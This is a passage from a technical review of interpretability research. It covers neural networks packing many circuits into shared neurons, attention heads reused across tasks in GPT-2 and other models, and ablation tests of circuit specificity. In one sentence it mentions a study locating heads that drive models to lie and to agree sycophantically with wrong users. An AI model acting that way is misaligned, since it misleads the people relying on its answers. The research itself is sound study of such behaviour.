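The calculation above holds for one layer, but its original extension to several layers was incorrect. A 2025 revision traced what happens to the noise in later layers, using a plain MLP with D neurons per layer and small circuits with d neurons per layer.

When a single circuit is active, some of its activity leaks into the inactive circuits that share its neurons, at a strength of about √(d/D). The weights of those inactive circuits still process the leaked signal and pass the result to the next layer, where it leaks back into the active circuit. Together, the nearly T inactive circuits multiply the noise by about √(Td/D) at each layer. This multiplier is above 1 whenever packing is worthwhile, because if Td were no greater than D, every circuit could have its own neurons. With 1,000 circuits of 4 neurons in layers of 1,000, the noise doubles with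 each layer.

The revised construction blocks most of this noise by using the flat part of the ReLU. It requires an inactive circuit to output exactly zero even when its input contains a little noise. Neurons that belong only to inactive circuits then stay at zero, so noise can travel only through the neurons of active circuits. The construction also copies each small neuron onto S large ones, arranged so that any two circuits share at most one large neuron. It reshuffles this arrangement at every layer so that the same circuits don't interfere with each other repeatedly.

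From the second layer on, each layer then adds squared noise of about

k × T × (d/D)²

to an active circuit. The noise now accumulates by addition, where before it multiplied. The capacity is about (D/d)²/k circuits if the typical error has to be small, and about (D/d)²/k² if every circuit has to work on every input, again ignoring logarithms. The main conclusion of the original version therefore survived, since its formula also gives (D/d)²/k when M = D and m = d.

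The repair also implies that each circuit should use only a small fraction of the neurons, because every neuron that passes a signal also passes noise. A circuit in such a network has a boundary, although many other circuits use the neurons inside it.

### A test with rotations

The researchers then tested the revised construction by writing the weights of an MLP by hand. Each of its small circuits rotates a two-dimensional vector by its own fixed angle, once per layer, but only if an on/off signal α equals 1. Two of the circuit's four neurons carry the vector, and the other two pass α through a step function:

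ReLU(2α − 0.5) − ReLU(2α − 1.5)

This is 0 for any α up to 0.25 and 1 for any α from 0.75 upwards, so a leaked signal of 0.1 becomes 0 and a weakened signal of 0.9 returns to 1. An ordinary rotation would pass every small error on, so the researchers made the rotations conditional. They also had to change how they embedded the circuits, because the construction had assumed that the weights of different circuits are uncorrelated, but all the rotation circuits use the same weights for α.

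In the main test, each layer had 1,000 neurons and held 557 circuits, with six copies of each circuit's neurons. If each circuit had its own block of neurons, the layer would have held 250. With one circuit active at a time, the average circuit did better than always guessing the mean for the first four of its five rotations. With more active, it did so for the first three. The worst circuits failed much sooner, and with two circuits active, only the first rotation worked for all 557.

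In the later layers, the errors grew faster than the theory predicted. Once the noise in an inactive circuit passes the tolerance of the step function, that circuit switches on and adds noise of its own, which switches on others. The researchers call this a seizure. The 557-circuit network had a value of T(d/D)² of

557 × (4/1,000)² ≈ 0.0089

which corresponds to noise of about 9% of the signal per layer with one circuit active. One of the researchers later put the working regime at values below about 0.004.

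That figure is a reading of the rotation experiments. It applies to the revised construction as adapted for these circuits, and not to the 2024 version with a residual stream. If we treat it as a fixed ceiling, the number of circuits that can share a layer is 0.004 × (D/d)², while the number that can have their own neurons is D/d:

| D/d | Dedicated blocks | Theory without constants, one circuit active | Sharing, with T(d/D)² at 0.004 |
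|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 40 |
| 250 | 250 | 62,500 | 250 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 4,000 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 100,000,000 | 400,000 |

At a ratio of 100, sharing neurons is worse than giving each circuit its own. The two are equal at 250, the ratio in the test, so the 557 circuits in the test were already more than the network could run reliably. Sharing holds 4 times as many circuits as separate neurons do at a ratio of 1,000, and 40 times as many at 10,000. The constant omitted from the asymptotic formula is therefore large enough to reverse the formula's conclusion for small networks.

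The ratio depends on circuit size as well as network size, so this method of sharing favours very small circuits. A layer of 4,000 neurons has a ratio of 1,000 for circuits of four neurons but only 40 for circuits of a hundred. At a ratio of 40, the method would fit six circuits, while dedicated blocks would fit 40.

The larger rows are extrapolations and could be too high or too low. The theory includes a factor of log T that would lower the limit as networks grow. Deeper circuits would also lower it, because noise builds up with every layer, and so would having more circuits active at once. For the rotation circuits, with a vector of length 1, the predicted squared error after the first layer is 0 with one circuit active but about 0.033 with two. Extra layers that only remove noise, like those of Hänni and colleagues, might raise the limit, but they would use neurons and could correct only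 signals with a fixed set of allowed values, such as α.

### Does training find such packings?

A network with hand-written weights shows that separate circuits can share neurons. The evidence on whether training produces such sharing comes mainly from very small networks.

Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 inputs, few of which were active at a time. It did better than a network that computes 50 of the functions and ignores the rest, which suggested computation in superposition. Bhagat and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found that the advantage came from the architecture, which mixed some of each input into the targets for the others. Without this mixing, the network did no better than simple baselines.

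Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the mixing and trained the network to minimise the fourth power of its errors instead of the square. If one solution computes 50 functions perfectly and makes an error of 0.5 on the other 50, while another makes an error of 0.4 on all 100, the average squared error is 0.125 for the first and 0.16 for the second, so the usual loss favours ignoring half the functions. The average fourth power is 0.031 for the first and 0.026 for the second, which favours sharing the neurons among all 100. The network trained this way learned all 100 functions about equally well. Each input activated its own set of five to seven neurons, and the output weights read the answer from nearly the same set.

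This is close to the random subsets that Hänni and colleagues proposed, and it emerged in training without hand-written weights. But it depended on the loss function. When trained on squared error, the same network still computed only half the functions. Newgas trained networks on the pairwise AND task itself and found dense circuits, which spread each AND over many neurons, unlike the sparse circuits in the theory.

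Another experiment, in *Computation in Superposition*, shows that a network can share neurons in two quite different ways on a single task, recognising the full names of eight athletes from separate first-name and last-name inputs. The hand-built solution has six neurons. Each neuron responds to four of the athletes, so it holds part of four unrelated facts, and each athlete activates three neurons. "Peyton Manning" gets three votes and "Peyton Ruth" gets two, so a threshold of 2.5 separates the real name from the false one.

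When the researchers trained a six-neuron network, a couple of its neurons worked this way. Others worked in pairs on a simpler principle. Training had in effect given each first name a number and the matching last name its negative, such as +2 for Peyton and −2 for Manning. A correct name sums to 0, and any wrong combination activates one neuron of the pair, which counts against it. Two such neurons can handle any number of athletes if no two athletes share a first or last name. These neurons also serve every athlete, but they use the same computation for all of them.

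The 2025 revision was meant to solve the problem of leaked noise returning to the active circuits, which happens only from the second layer on. These small networks and the 100-function network each have a single layer of neurons, so they don't test it. In some preliminary experiments, adding noise to the inputs of one-layer networks, to imitate the later layers of a deep network, led training to connect each circuit to fewer neurons, as the theory predicts.

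There is little evidence yet from language models. Early attempts to split GPT-2 small's weights into independent pieces with parameter decomposition methods (covered in a later section) rarely found more pieces than a layer has neurons. If that holds up, the model has far fewer circuits than the theoretical limit, and its many abilities may depend on a smaller number of general circuits.

### What overlap can and cannot show

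In the rotation network, each circuit uses 24 of a layer's 1,000 neurons and shares some of them with about 80 of the other 556 circuits. No circuit uses another's result. All of them perform rotations, but that isn't why they share neurons, because the method that assigns the neurons ignores what the circuits compute. The network illustrates the first section's point that overlap alone can't show that two tasks share a computation.

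The measured overlap between circuits in this network depends on the unit of analysis. If the nodes are whole MLP blocks, all the circuits have the same nodes, so their overlap is 1. Ablating a block would stop all 557 circuits, so the specificity gap (how much more a circuit's removal harms its own task than other tasks) would be close to zero. If the nodes are neurons, two circuits that share any neurons in a layer have 4 of their 44 distinct neurons in common, an overlap of 0.09. Ablating one circuit's 24 neurons would stop that circuit but remove only about a sixth of the signal from each of the 80 or so others that share neurons with it, so the gap would be large.

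This kind of packing explains heavy overlap in neurons less easily than overlap in whole blocks, because the construction limits noise by having any two circuits share few neurons. Heavy neuron overlap still doesn't prove that the circuits share computation, since training may pack circuits in other ways, such as the dense ones that Newgas found.

Moving an intermediate result from one task to another, as Feucht and colleagues did with sums from questions about months, gives stronger evidence that the tasks share more than neurons. Unrelated circuits that only share neurons could not use each other's results, because each reads its own combination of neurons and most of the other's result would be noise to it.

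Decoding a result from shared neurons is weaker evidence that the network uses that result. Hänni and colleagues proved that the AND of any two features can be read off approximately from a sufficiently wide layer with random weights, even though the network hasn't been trained to use it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), ranks claims about a feature on a scale and places successful decoding near the bottom. Claims near the top require changing the feature and measuring the effect on behaviour.

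The constructions also depend on assumptions that may not hold in language models. They need circuits that are rarely active together, but some computations, such as keeping track of grammar, are probably useful for almost every word. The more circuits are active at once, the less the network gains from packing. The constructions also treat circuits as unrelated, while much of what a language model learns is related. "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The capital of France is" both lead to "Paris", so a model could use the same neurons to produce both answers. Such sharing does reflect a common computation, and we can't tell from the theory how much of the overlap measured in language models is of this kind.

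## Cases where one set of attention heads serves two tasks

Overlap alone can't show that two tasks share a computation, so several groups have checked whether shared attention heads do the same job in both tasks. The most detailed study compares IOI with questions about the colours of objects, and uses knowledge of the first task to correct a model's errors on the second.

### Induction heads

The induction head is the simplest reused part, and it also appears in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines it by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. At a token that has occurred before, the head attends to the token that followed it the first time and raises that token's logit. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it favours "sat". The rule works for any tokens, so any task whose prompt contains a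 repetition can use it.

In a model with 13 billion parameters, Olsson and colleagues found heads that meet this definition and also match more abstract patterns. When the model is processing the French version of an English sentence, one head attends to the English word whose translation should come next. Another handles lines such as "June grape: 1" and "March snake: 0", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. On similar prompts, about 65% of this head's attention from each colon went to earlier lines of the same category. Olsson and colleagues describe these examples as anecdotal. They also proposed that induction heads produce most in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it reads more of a text, but their evidence in large models is mainly correlational.

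In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function vector heads, whose outputs encode the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. The top 2% of heads of each kind did not overlap in seven of their 12 models, and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five. But the function vector heads also scored higher on induction than about 90–95% of all heads, and the induction heads ranked similarly high on the function vector score. Researchers can therefore easily credit a head with the wrong job.

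Ablating induction heads lowered accuracy on tasks with ten worked examples more than ablating random heads did. But when Yin and Steinhardt ablated induction heads and left the top function vector heads intact, accuracy in models above a billion parameters fell about as much as it did with random ablation. Ablating function vector heads while leaving the top induction heads intact still lowered accuracy considerably. Much of the apparent contribution of induction heads to these tasks therefore came from heads that are also function vector heads.

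Induction heads mattered more for the measure Olsson and colleagues used, which compares the model's loss at the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports the same division in three more models.

### Names and colours in GPT-2 medium

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, asked whether a whole circuit can serve two tasks. They compared IOI with Coloured Objects, a task adapted from the BIG-Bench collection of tests. A typical prompt gives one solved example, then lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter and asks for the colour of the pencil. These prompts are worded very differently from IOI sentences, but both tasks require the model to copy one of several candidates from the prompt.

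GPT-2 small does badly on Coloured Objects, so the researchers used GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers of 16 heads. On 1,000 IOI sentences, it always ranked the right name above the other one. On 1,000 Coloured Objects prompts, it always predicted one of the three colours in the question, but the right one only 49.6% of the time.

They first repeated the IOI analysis and found duplicate token, induction, inhibition and mover heads in the same roles as in GPT-2 small. The negative mover head, 19.1, behaved differently. The negative heads in GPT-2 small lower the logit of the right answer, but head 19.1 attends to the repeated name and lowers that name's logit. It had the largest effect of any head on the model's preference for the right answer.

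Path patching on Coloured Objects revealed a similar sequence:

1. At the second mention of "pencil", duplicate token and induction heads such as 6.4 and 9.3 attend to the first mention or to the token after it.
2. Content gatherer heads (11.6, 11.7 and 12.15) attend from the end of the prompt to the question, especially to "pencil", and carry this information to the last token.
3. Mover heads, most importantly 15.14 and 16.15, attend to the colours and copy one of them.

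The content gatherers direct the mover heads towards the right answer, whereas the inhibition heads in IOI direct them away from the wrong one. When Merullo and colleagues blocked the content gatherers' attention to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, close to guessing among three colours. Doing the same to three random heads from the same layers left accuracy at 49.9%.

The researchers then took the top 2% of heads at each stage of path patching for each task. Of the 32 heads selected, 25 belonged to both circuits, a Jaccard overlap of 78%. The other seven were the three inhibition heads and the negative mover head, which only IOI uses, and the three content gatherers, which only Coloured Objects uses. Random sets of 29 and 28 heads, the sizes of the two circuits, would share about two of the model's 384 heads.

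The 78% overlap depends on the 2% cutoff, which Merullo and colleagues chose as the lowest that included the heads they considered part of either circuit. They acknowledge that they have no exact way to quantify overlap. The shared heads also differ in importance between the tasks. Head 18.5 matters much more for IOI, while 15.14 is the most important mover head for Coloured Objects. The researchers patched only attention heads and let the MLP blocks run normally, so the 78% doesn't reflect any differences in how the two tasks use those blocks.

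### Repairing the colour task

The inhibition heads were active on Coloured Objects but didn't help. They attended to all three colours in the question and to the answer in the solved example, so they didn't separate the right colour from the wrong ones. Patching these heads improved the model's logit difference by 1–3%. Head 19.1 attended mostly to the first token of the prompt, which often means a head is doing nothing.

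If the mover heads respond to inhibition the same way in both tasks, the right inhibition signal should correct the model's mistakes. To test this, Merullo and colleagues forced the three inhibition heads (12.3, 13.4 and 13.13) and head 19.1 to split their attention equally between the two wrong colours.

| Heads adjusted | Accuracy on Coloured Objects |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover head only | 78.1% |
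| Three inhibition heads only | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The intervention introduced no new mistakes, and the later heads changed as expected from the IOI circuit. On the 496 prompts that the model already answered correctly, the mover heads' attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7% on average and their attention to the right colour rose by 2.7%. The mover heads' direct contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. Among all the unadjusted heads, those with a larger original effect on the answer tended to gain more (a rank correlation of 0.69).

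The repair is stronger evidence of reuse than the 78% overlap, which could occur even if each head performed two unrelated computations. It tests a prediction from IOI that a signal from the inhibition heads will move the mover heads' attention away from whatever the inhibition heads attend to. The mover heads responded this way to colours, although the prompts contain no names to choose between. There would be no reason to expect this response if the two tasks shared heads but not computations.

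The improvement from the inhibition heads alone, together with the changes in the mover heads, supports this conclusion better than the repair to head 19.1 does. That head directly lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, so pointing it at the wrong colours would help even if the tasks shared nothing else.

The researchers also needed to know the right answer in order to choose where the heads should attend. The experiment therefore shows that the last part of the IOI circuit can work on colours, but not that GPT-2 medium can produce the necessary signal itself. They speculate that information about which object the question concerns reaches the last token too late for the inhibition heads to use. The content gatherers are in layers 11 and 12, and the inhibition heads in layers 12 and 13.

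The repair also complicates the idea of a circuit boundary. The inhibition heads fall outside the Coloured Objects circuit because they don't help the unmodified model, but they connect to the mover heads inside it and can change the answer.

### Two tasks that share less

Merullo and colleagues chose Coloured Objects because it seemed to need a strategy like the one in the IOI circuit, so the 78% is not an estimate of how much two arbitrary tasks share. For comparison, they analysed two tasks that looked less similar. In the greater-than task, the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. The other task asks for capital cities, as in "The capital of France is".

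The greater-than circuit has 18 components and shares three with IOI (17%) and four with Coloured Objects (22%). The three that all these tasks use are induction heads, and the fourth is a mover head. The capitals circuit has 16 components and shares four, all mover heads, with both IOI and Coloured Objects (25%).

Much of the gap between these percentages and 78% comes from MLP blocks. The IOI and Coloured Objects circuits contain only attention heads, while half or more of the components in the other two circuits are MLP blocks, which therefore count as unshared. The percentages also divide by the size of one circuit rather than the union of two. Counting only attention heads gives a different picture:

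| Circuit | MLP blocks | Attention heads | Heads shared with IOI | Heads shared with Coloured Objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | 9 | 9 | 3 | 4 |
| Capital cities | 9 | 7 | 4 | 4 |

By this count, more than half of the heads for capital cities also serve IOI. The shared heads find earlier tokens and copy information from them, which many tasks require. In the greater-than task, the MLP blocks do most of the year comparison. In the capitals task, they build the representation of the country from which the mover heads extract the city. Greater-than is a counterexample to the idea that any two tasks have nearly the same circuit, since most of its heads don't appear in the IOI circuit.

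### Continuing numbers and months

In *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, Lan, Torr and Barez (2023) deliberately chose tasks with a common abstraction. Each prompt contains an increasing sequence of numerals, number words or months, and the model has to give the next member. For example, a prompt might mention people born in February, March and April, then ask for another person's birth month.

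In GPT-2 small, the researchers replaced one component's output at a time with its average over prompts with scrambled sequences. They kept a component in the circuit if removing it lowered the model's score below 80% of the original. Four heads were important in all three circuits. The table shows how much performance fell when they removed each head from the circuit.

| Head | Numerals | Number words | Months |
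|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 44% | 79% | 52% |
| 4.4 | 33% | 34% | 73% |
| 7.11 | 42% | 45% | 45% |
| 9.1 | 35% | 28% | 43% |

Head 4.4 appears to detect members of an ordered sequence. When a prompt contained months in order and numerals out of order, the head attended from months to other months but not from numerals to other numerals. Head 7.11 passes information about the sequence to the last token. Head 9.1 attends to the latest member and promotes the next one, though MLP block 9 seems to be mainly responsible for finding the next member. For most prompts, the right answer doesn't appear in the model's intermediate predictions until after that block, and ablating the block lowered performance by more than 90%.

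Some of this sharing extends beyond sequence tasks. Wang and colleagues had already identified head 0.1 as a duplicate token head in the IOI circuit, so its large effect on all three tasks is weak evidence that it is specific to counting.

Lan and colleagues found heads with similar roles in Llama-2-7B, a much larger model with 1,024 heads. Head 5.25 detects sequences, and head 20.17 attends to the latest member of the sequence and promotes its successor. Removing head 20.17 lowered performance by 57% on numerals, 40% on number words and 27% on months. The circuits for these three tasks contained 80 to 100 components.

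They then ablated components from these circuits and tested Llama-2-7B on arithmetic. The model failed on 98–100% of the two-digit additions and 92–96% of the subtractions, depending on which sequence task had supplied the components. When random components were ablated, it failed on 33% of the additions and 20% of the subtractions. This is evidence that arithmetic and sequence continuation use some of the same heads. The next section discusses whether those heads are specific to numerical tasks or whether ablating them would also damage tasks without numbers.

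### Combining circuits for string edits

Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, studied a transformer with 58 million parameters, which they had trained on ten ways of editing a string of symbols. It is neither a single-task network nor a broadly trained model. Given A B C D, for example, some of the operations produce:

- copy: A B C D
- echo: A B C D D
- repeat: A B C D A B C D
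- reverse: D C B A
- swap: D B C A
- shift: B C D A

Researchers found a circuit for each of several operations, including copy, echo, repeat and swap, by training a mask that kept as few neuron activations as possible while preserving the model's output. Most pairs of circuits had an overlap of 0.20 to 0.30. The copy circuit was the smallest and lay largely inside the others. The echo, repeat and swap circuits could also copy, but the copy circuit couldn't do their tasks.

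Overlap did not reliably predict whether one circuit could perform another's task. The reverse, swap and shift circuits overlapped more than most, at 0.36 to 0.42, yet they performed worse on other operations than several circuits that shared fewer neurons. Averaging faithfulness over whole outputs could also make a circuit look more general than it was. The copy circuit had a faithfulness of 0.64 on the swap task, where 1 means that its output probabilities match the full model's, but only 0.01 at the positions where copying and swapping give different answers.

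Mondorf and colleagues next combined pairs of circuits by keeping every neuron that belonged to either one. Neither the repeat nor the reverse circuit could perform echo, but their union did so with 78% accuracy. The swap and repeat circuits scored 27% and 12% on reverse, and their union scored 56%. But this union scored zero on repeat, compared with 86% for the repeat circuit alone.

The researchers take these results as evidence of some modularity. But the full model had already learned every operation, so a union of circuits might gain an ability by restoring more of the model's ordinary computation rather than by combining two smaller functions. The researchers suggest that adding the second circuit shifts the first one's activations towards a task the model already knows. Shi and colleagues demonstrated composition more directly in their test with arithmetic rules, where they passed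 one circuit's output to another as input.

The boundaries of these circuits also depended on the ablation method. Five searches for one operation's circuit, each with a different random seed, found exactly the same neurons. But replacing activations with zero instead of their average produced noticeably different circuits for the same operation, even when both circuits were faithful.

### Larger models

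Merullo and colleagues made a preliminary comparison of IOI and Coloured Objects in larger versions of GPT-2 by listing the ten heads with the greatest direct effect on the answer to each task. The two lists shared five heads in GPT-2 Large, which has 720 heads, and none in GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200. But four of the ten IOI heads in GPT-2 XL also acted as mover heads on Coloured Objects, and one acted as a negative mover head on both tasks. The researchers suggest that larger models have more paths for the same kind of computation, so two tasks can use similar mechanisms through different heads.

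Studies of newer models report a mixture of shared and separate heads. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) looks for heads that serve both lying and sycophancy, defined here as agreeing with a user who is wrong. A head counts as shared only if it ranks near the top on both tasks when the prompts have unrelated content, and writes in similar directions for both. The second condition helps rule out heads that perform a different computation for each task. In Llama-3.3-70B, the shared heads were sufficient to produce the behaviour but not uniquely necessary for it.

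*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) compares two styles of prompt for the same task. On average, the two styles shared 73% of the heads that represent the task, and these heads produced the same outputs for both. Similar tasks, such as retrieving different kinds of facts, also shared many of these heads, while unrelated tasks often used different ones. When two tasks shared a head, it often produced a different output for each.

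A shared component can also be hard to see when each search finds a different set of heads. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) examines contextual entrainment, the tendency of models to reuse material from their prompts. Prompts about different relations led to different sets of heads, but the sets repeatedly contained a common component whose effect carried over to other kinds of relation.

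Reuse can also extend from artificial prompts to ordinary language. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) selected eight of the 384 heads in Pythia-410M using prompts that contained long runs of symbols in different proportions, followed by a request for a yes or no answer. They then gave the model sixteen reports on a question such as whether an item was open or closed, and asked whether more reports supported one state than the other. Ablating the eight heads lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random sets of the same size from the same layers. The two tasks are again similar, since both involve weighing the amounts of two kinds of evidence.

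## Ablation tests of whether a circuit belongs to one task

Lan and colleagues found that ablating parts of Llama-2-7B's circuits for continuing sequences also ruined its arithmetic. These parts may be specific to numerical tasks, or almost every task may need them. Ablating random parts as a control can't distinguish these possibilities, so Li and Subramani compared each task's circuit with the circuits of other tasks. They found that ablating a circuit of attention heads and MLP blocks harms other tasks about as much as its own. Two other studies report largely separate circuits for different kinds of task, but they compared different parts of the model and used different tests.

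### Six tasks in five small models

Li and Subramani chose tasks that differ widely in what they require. Each has a clean input and a corrupted input with a different answer:

| Task | What the model does | How the corrupted input differs |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | adds two two-digit numbers | a different sum |
| Boolean Logic | evaluates an expression such as "true and (false or true)" | one small change that reverses the answer |
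| IOI | completes a sentence with the right name | the two names swap roles |
| CopyColors | reads about coloured objects and picks a lettered answer | the same choices in another order |
| ARC Easy and ARC Challenge | answer multiple-choice science exam questions | the same choices in another order |

In the three multiple-choice tasks, the original and corrupted prompts contain the same question, so an activation that depends only on the question is identical in both and scores zero. The circuits for the science questions therefore contain parts that help find the letter of the right answer, but they may omit parts that recall the science.

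Li and Subramani tested Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version, and Qwen3 4B. They ran the experiment once on attention heads and MLP blocks and once on individual MLP neurons. Each time, they ranked the components on 1,000 inputs per task, with EAP-IG or RelP, and built each circuit from those in the top 10% on at least half the inputs. They then set the circuit's activations to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new inputs.

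| Measure | Heads and blocks, EAP-IG | Heads and blocks, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse across inputs | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Mean necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Mean specificity gap, in points | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Circuits of heads and blocks are consistent across inputs but not specific to a task. Under EAP-IG, about nine tenths of a typical input's circuit belonged to the task's circuit, yet ablating the task's circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 points more than ablating another task's circuit did. Ablating a neuron circuit harms its own task much more than other tasks, but few neurons recur from one input to the next.

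Lan and colleagues' result in Llama-2-7B doesn't show that sequences and arithmetic share anything specific to numbers. In Li and Subramani's models, ablating the circuits of five non-arithmetic tasks harmed addition about as much, on average, as ablating addition's own circuit. Those models differ from Llama-2-7B, so this doesn't prove that the same thing happened there.

The consistency of the larger parts depends on the threshold. When Li and Subramani required a part to appear in 85% of inputs, mean reuse under EAP-IG fell to 60.8%, and when they required it in every input, to 38.5%. They also followed a smaller model, OLMo-2-1B, through pretraining on about 4 trillion tokens. Reuse at a 95% threshold was highest during the first 32 billion tokens, at 44–67% depending on the task, then declined and was below 27% on every task for most of the remaining training.

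Boolean Logic had low necessity throughout. This may be weak evidence about its circuit, because the intact models answered only 57–88% of the questions correctly, and guessing would get about half right.

### A circuit that contains almost every MLP block

Some of the consistency in the Gemma models follows from the way Li and Subramani set the boundary. Gemma 2 2B has 234 heads and blocks, so the top 10% contains 24 parts. EAP-IG gives nearly all of these places to MLP blocks, and the model has only 26. Any two circuits with 24 of the 26 blocks must share at least 22, so their overlap is at least

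22 / 26 ≈ 0.85

whatever the tasks are. The measured overlap between tasks in the two Gemma models ranged from 0.62 to 1.00, and Boolean Logic and IOI had identical circuits in at least one of them. The same arithmetic applies to two inputs of one task. High consistency and low specificity therefore have a common cause in these models, and neither reveals much about how the model does the task.

Ablation results are also hard to interpret for a circuit that contains 24 of the 26 MLP blocks. Zeroing that many blocks would probably break the model on any task, leaving little room for a gap. The random control is supposed to have the same mix of heads and blocks, but only two blocks are left outside the circuit.

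The other three models have less of this problem. Heads make up roughly half to three quarters of their EAP-IG circuits, and two tasks' circuits share 45–49% of their combined components, compared with more than 80% in the Gemma models. Their specificity gaps were still small, at −0.6 points in Llama 3.2 3B, 0.2 in its instruction-tuned version and 2.7 in Qwen3 4B. The lack of specificity therefore isn't only a result of filling the circuit with MLP blocks.

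In Llama 3.2 3B, all six task circuits shared 17 parts, of which 14 were MLP blocks, half of the model's 28. Li and Subramani examined the other three, which are attention heads, on 16 prompts from each task. Head 4.10 (head 10 of layer 4) sends 76% of its attention at the end of the prompt to the marker that begins the text and only 10% to the prompt itself, so it is probably idle. Head 15.18 sends 74% to the prompt, including about a third of its attention to the digits in addition problems and nearly half to the names in IOI sentences. Head 9.21 divides its attention between the opening marker and the prompt, and on the multiple-choice tasks it attends to the answer labels. The two heads that attend to the prompt seem to have the general-purpose job of looking up whatever matters in the current task. Li and Subramani did not analyse the 14 MLP blocks, so what most of the shared parts do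 is unknown.

Li and Subramani also tested whether the parts that two circuits don't share are specific to their own tasks. For each pair of tasks, they separately ablated the shared parts and the parts exclusive to each circuit. This time they used the strictest threshold, which requires a part to appear in every input's circuit. Ablating the shared parts did the most damage on every task except addition. Ablating the parts exclusive to one circuit usually harmed other tasks at least as much as that circuit's own task. Li and Subramani suggest that these exclusive parts are either noise from the attribution method or relevant to the task but not enough to support it by themselves.

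Addition was the exception, as ablating the parts exclusive to its circuit removed 95% of the model's accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. This may be partly because addition depends on more of the MLP blocks. In the two Llama models, a typical addition circuit contains all 28, while circuits for the other tasks average between 17 and 22. Nikankin and colleagues similarly found that most of the MLP blocks in Llama3-8B belong to its arithmetic circuit. Addition's specificity may therefore come from needing parts that the other tasks can do without, rather than from a separate adding module.

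### Neurons and sparse features

In Gemma 2 2B, the neuron circuit for ARC Challenge had only about 170 of the model's 239,616 neurons, but ablating it reduced accuracy on the task by more than half. The circuits of different tasks barely overlapped (at most 0.19), except those for ARC Easy and ARC Challenge, which come from the same benchmark and overlapped by 0.35–0.56. The specificity gap narrowed to 18.1 points under EAP-IG and 14.8 under RelP when Li and Subramani raised the share of neurons they took from each input from 10% to 30%.

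IOI was an exception, since ablating its neuron circuit left the model's accuracy on the task unchanged. This may be partly because neuron circuits contain no attention heads, and in GPT-2 small it is mostly attention heads that find and copy the name.

Li and Subramani also repeated their tests on Gemma 2 2B using sparse autoencoders, networks that re-describe a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. They used one autoencoder per layer, with about 426,000 features in total. The IOI circuit contained 256 features that recurred in at least half the sentences, and ablating them left accuracy at 100%. But ablating each sentence's own top 10% of features lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20, making that name at least 160,000 times less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template,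 while the features that select the name differ from sentence to sentence.

Researchers had hoped that features would be both specific and consistent, because a neuron may carry several meanings at once. In this model, they were only slightly more consistent than neurons:

| Parts (Gemma 2 2B, EAP-IG) | Mean reuse | Specificity gap, as a share of baseline accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and blocks | 91–100% (range over tasks) | −0.2% |
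| Neurons | 9.4% | 29.7% |
| Sparse features | 17.3% | 28.3% |

Most of the improvement over neurons came from addition, where reuse rose from 4% to 41%. The feature circuits were also about a tenth the size of the neuron circuits, averaging 226 features against 2,242 neurons. Using a dictionary four times as large didn't raise reuse on the three tasks where Li and Subramani tried it. The autoencoders also leave between 6% and 53% of the variation in activations unexplained, depending on the layer. Li and Subramani kept this part at its original value during the ablations, so whatever it contributes to a task stayed in place.

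### Two methods disagree about the same task

Changing the attribution method changed the circuits more than changing the task did. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23 at the level of heads and blocks, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. Two random sets, each containing 10% of a model's parts, would overlap by about 0.05, so the overlap between methods is above chance, but a circuit's boundary still depends heavily on the method used to find it.

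EAP-IG and RelP circuits differ partly in the kinds of parts they contain. In Gemma 2 2B, EAP-IG circuits consist almost entirely of MLP blocks, while MLP blocks make up between about a fifth and three fifths of RelP circuits, depending on the task. RelP circuits also lie later in the model. Li and Subramani computed RelP's scores on the corrupted input, which corresponds to pasting clean activations into a corrupted run, whereas EAP-IG averages over several points between the clean and corrupted inputs. Pasting in the opposite direction can reveal different parts even when both methods are accurate, as the hypothetical cases in the first section showed. Li and Subramani did not test how much of the disagreement comes from this difference in inputs.

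The method also affects specificity. The RelP gap of 5.4 points comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models, where it was about 13 points, compared with roughly zero in the other three models. Circuits that showed no specificity under EAP-IG, because they contained nearly every block, thus look moderately specific under RelP. But ablating RelP circuits of heads and blocks did little more harm to their own tasks than ablating random parts (mean necessity 0.11), so these circuits are weak evidence for specificity.

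### Grammar and reasoning tasks

In their 2025 study of whether models separate language from other abilities, Hanna and colleagues distinguished formal tasks, which require correct language, from functional tasks, which use language to do something else. The formal tasks included matching a verb to its subject, choosing "he" or "she", and forming the plural of an invented word. The functional tasks included IOI, tracking which object is in which box, and naming capital cities. They studied five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They built each circuit to recover 85% of the model's performance, and the circuits contained 0.7% to 3% of the model's edges.

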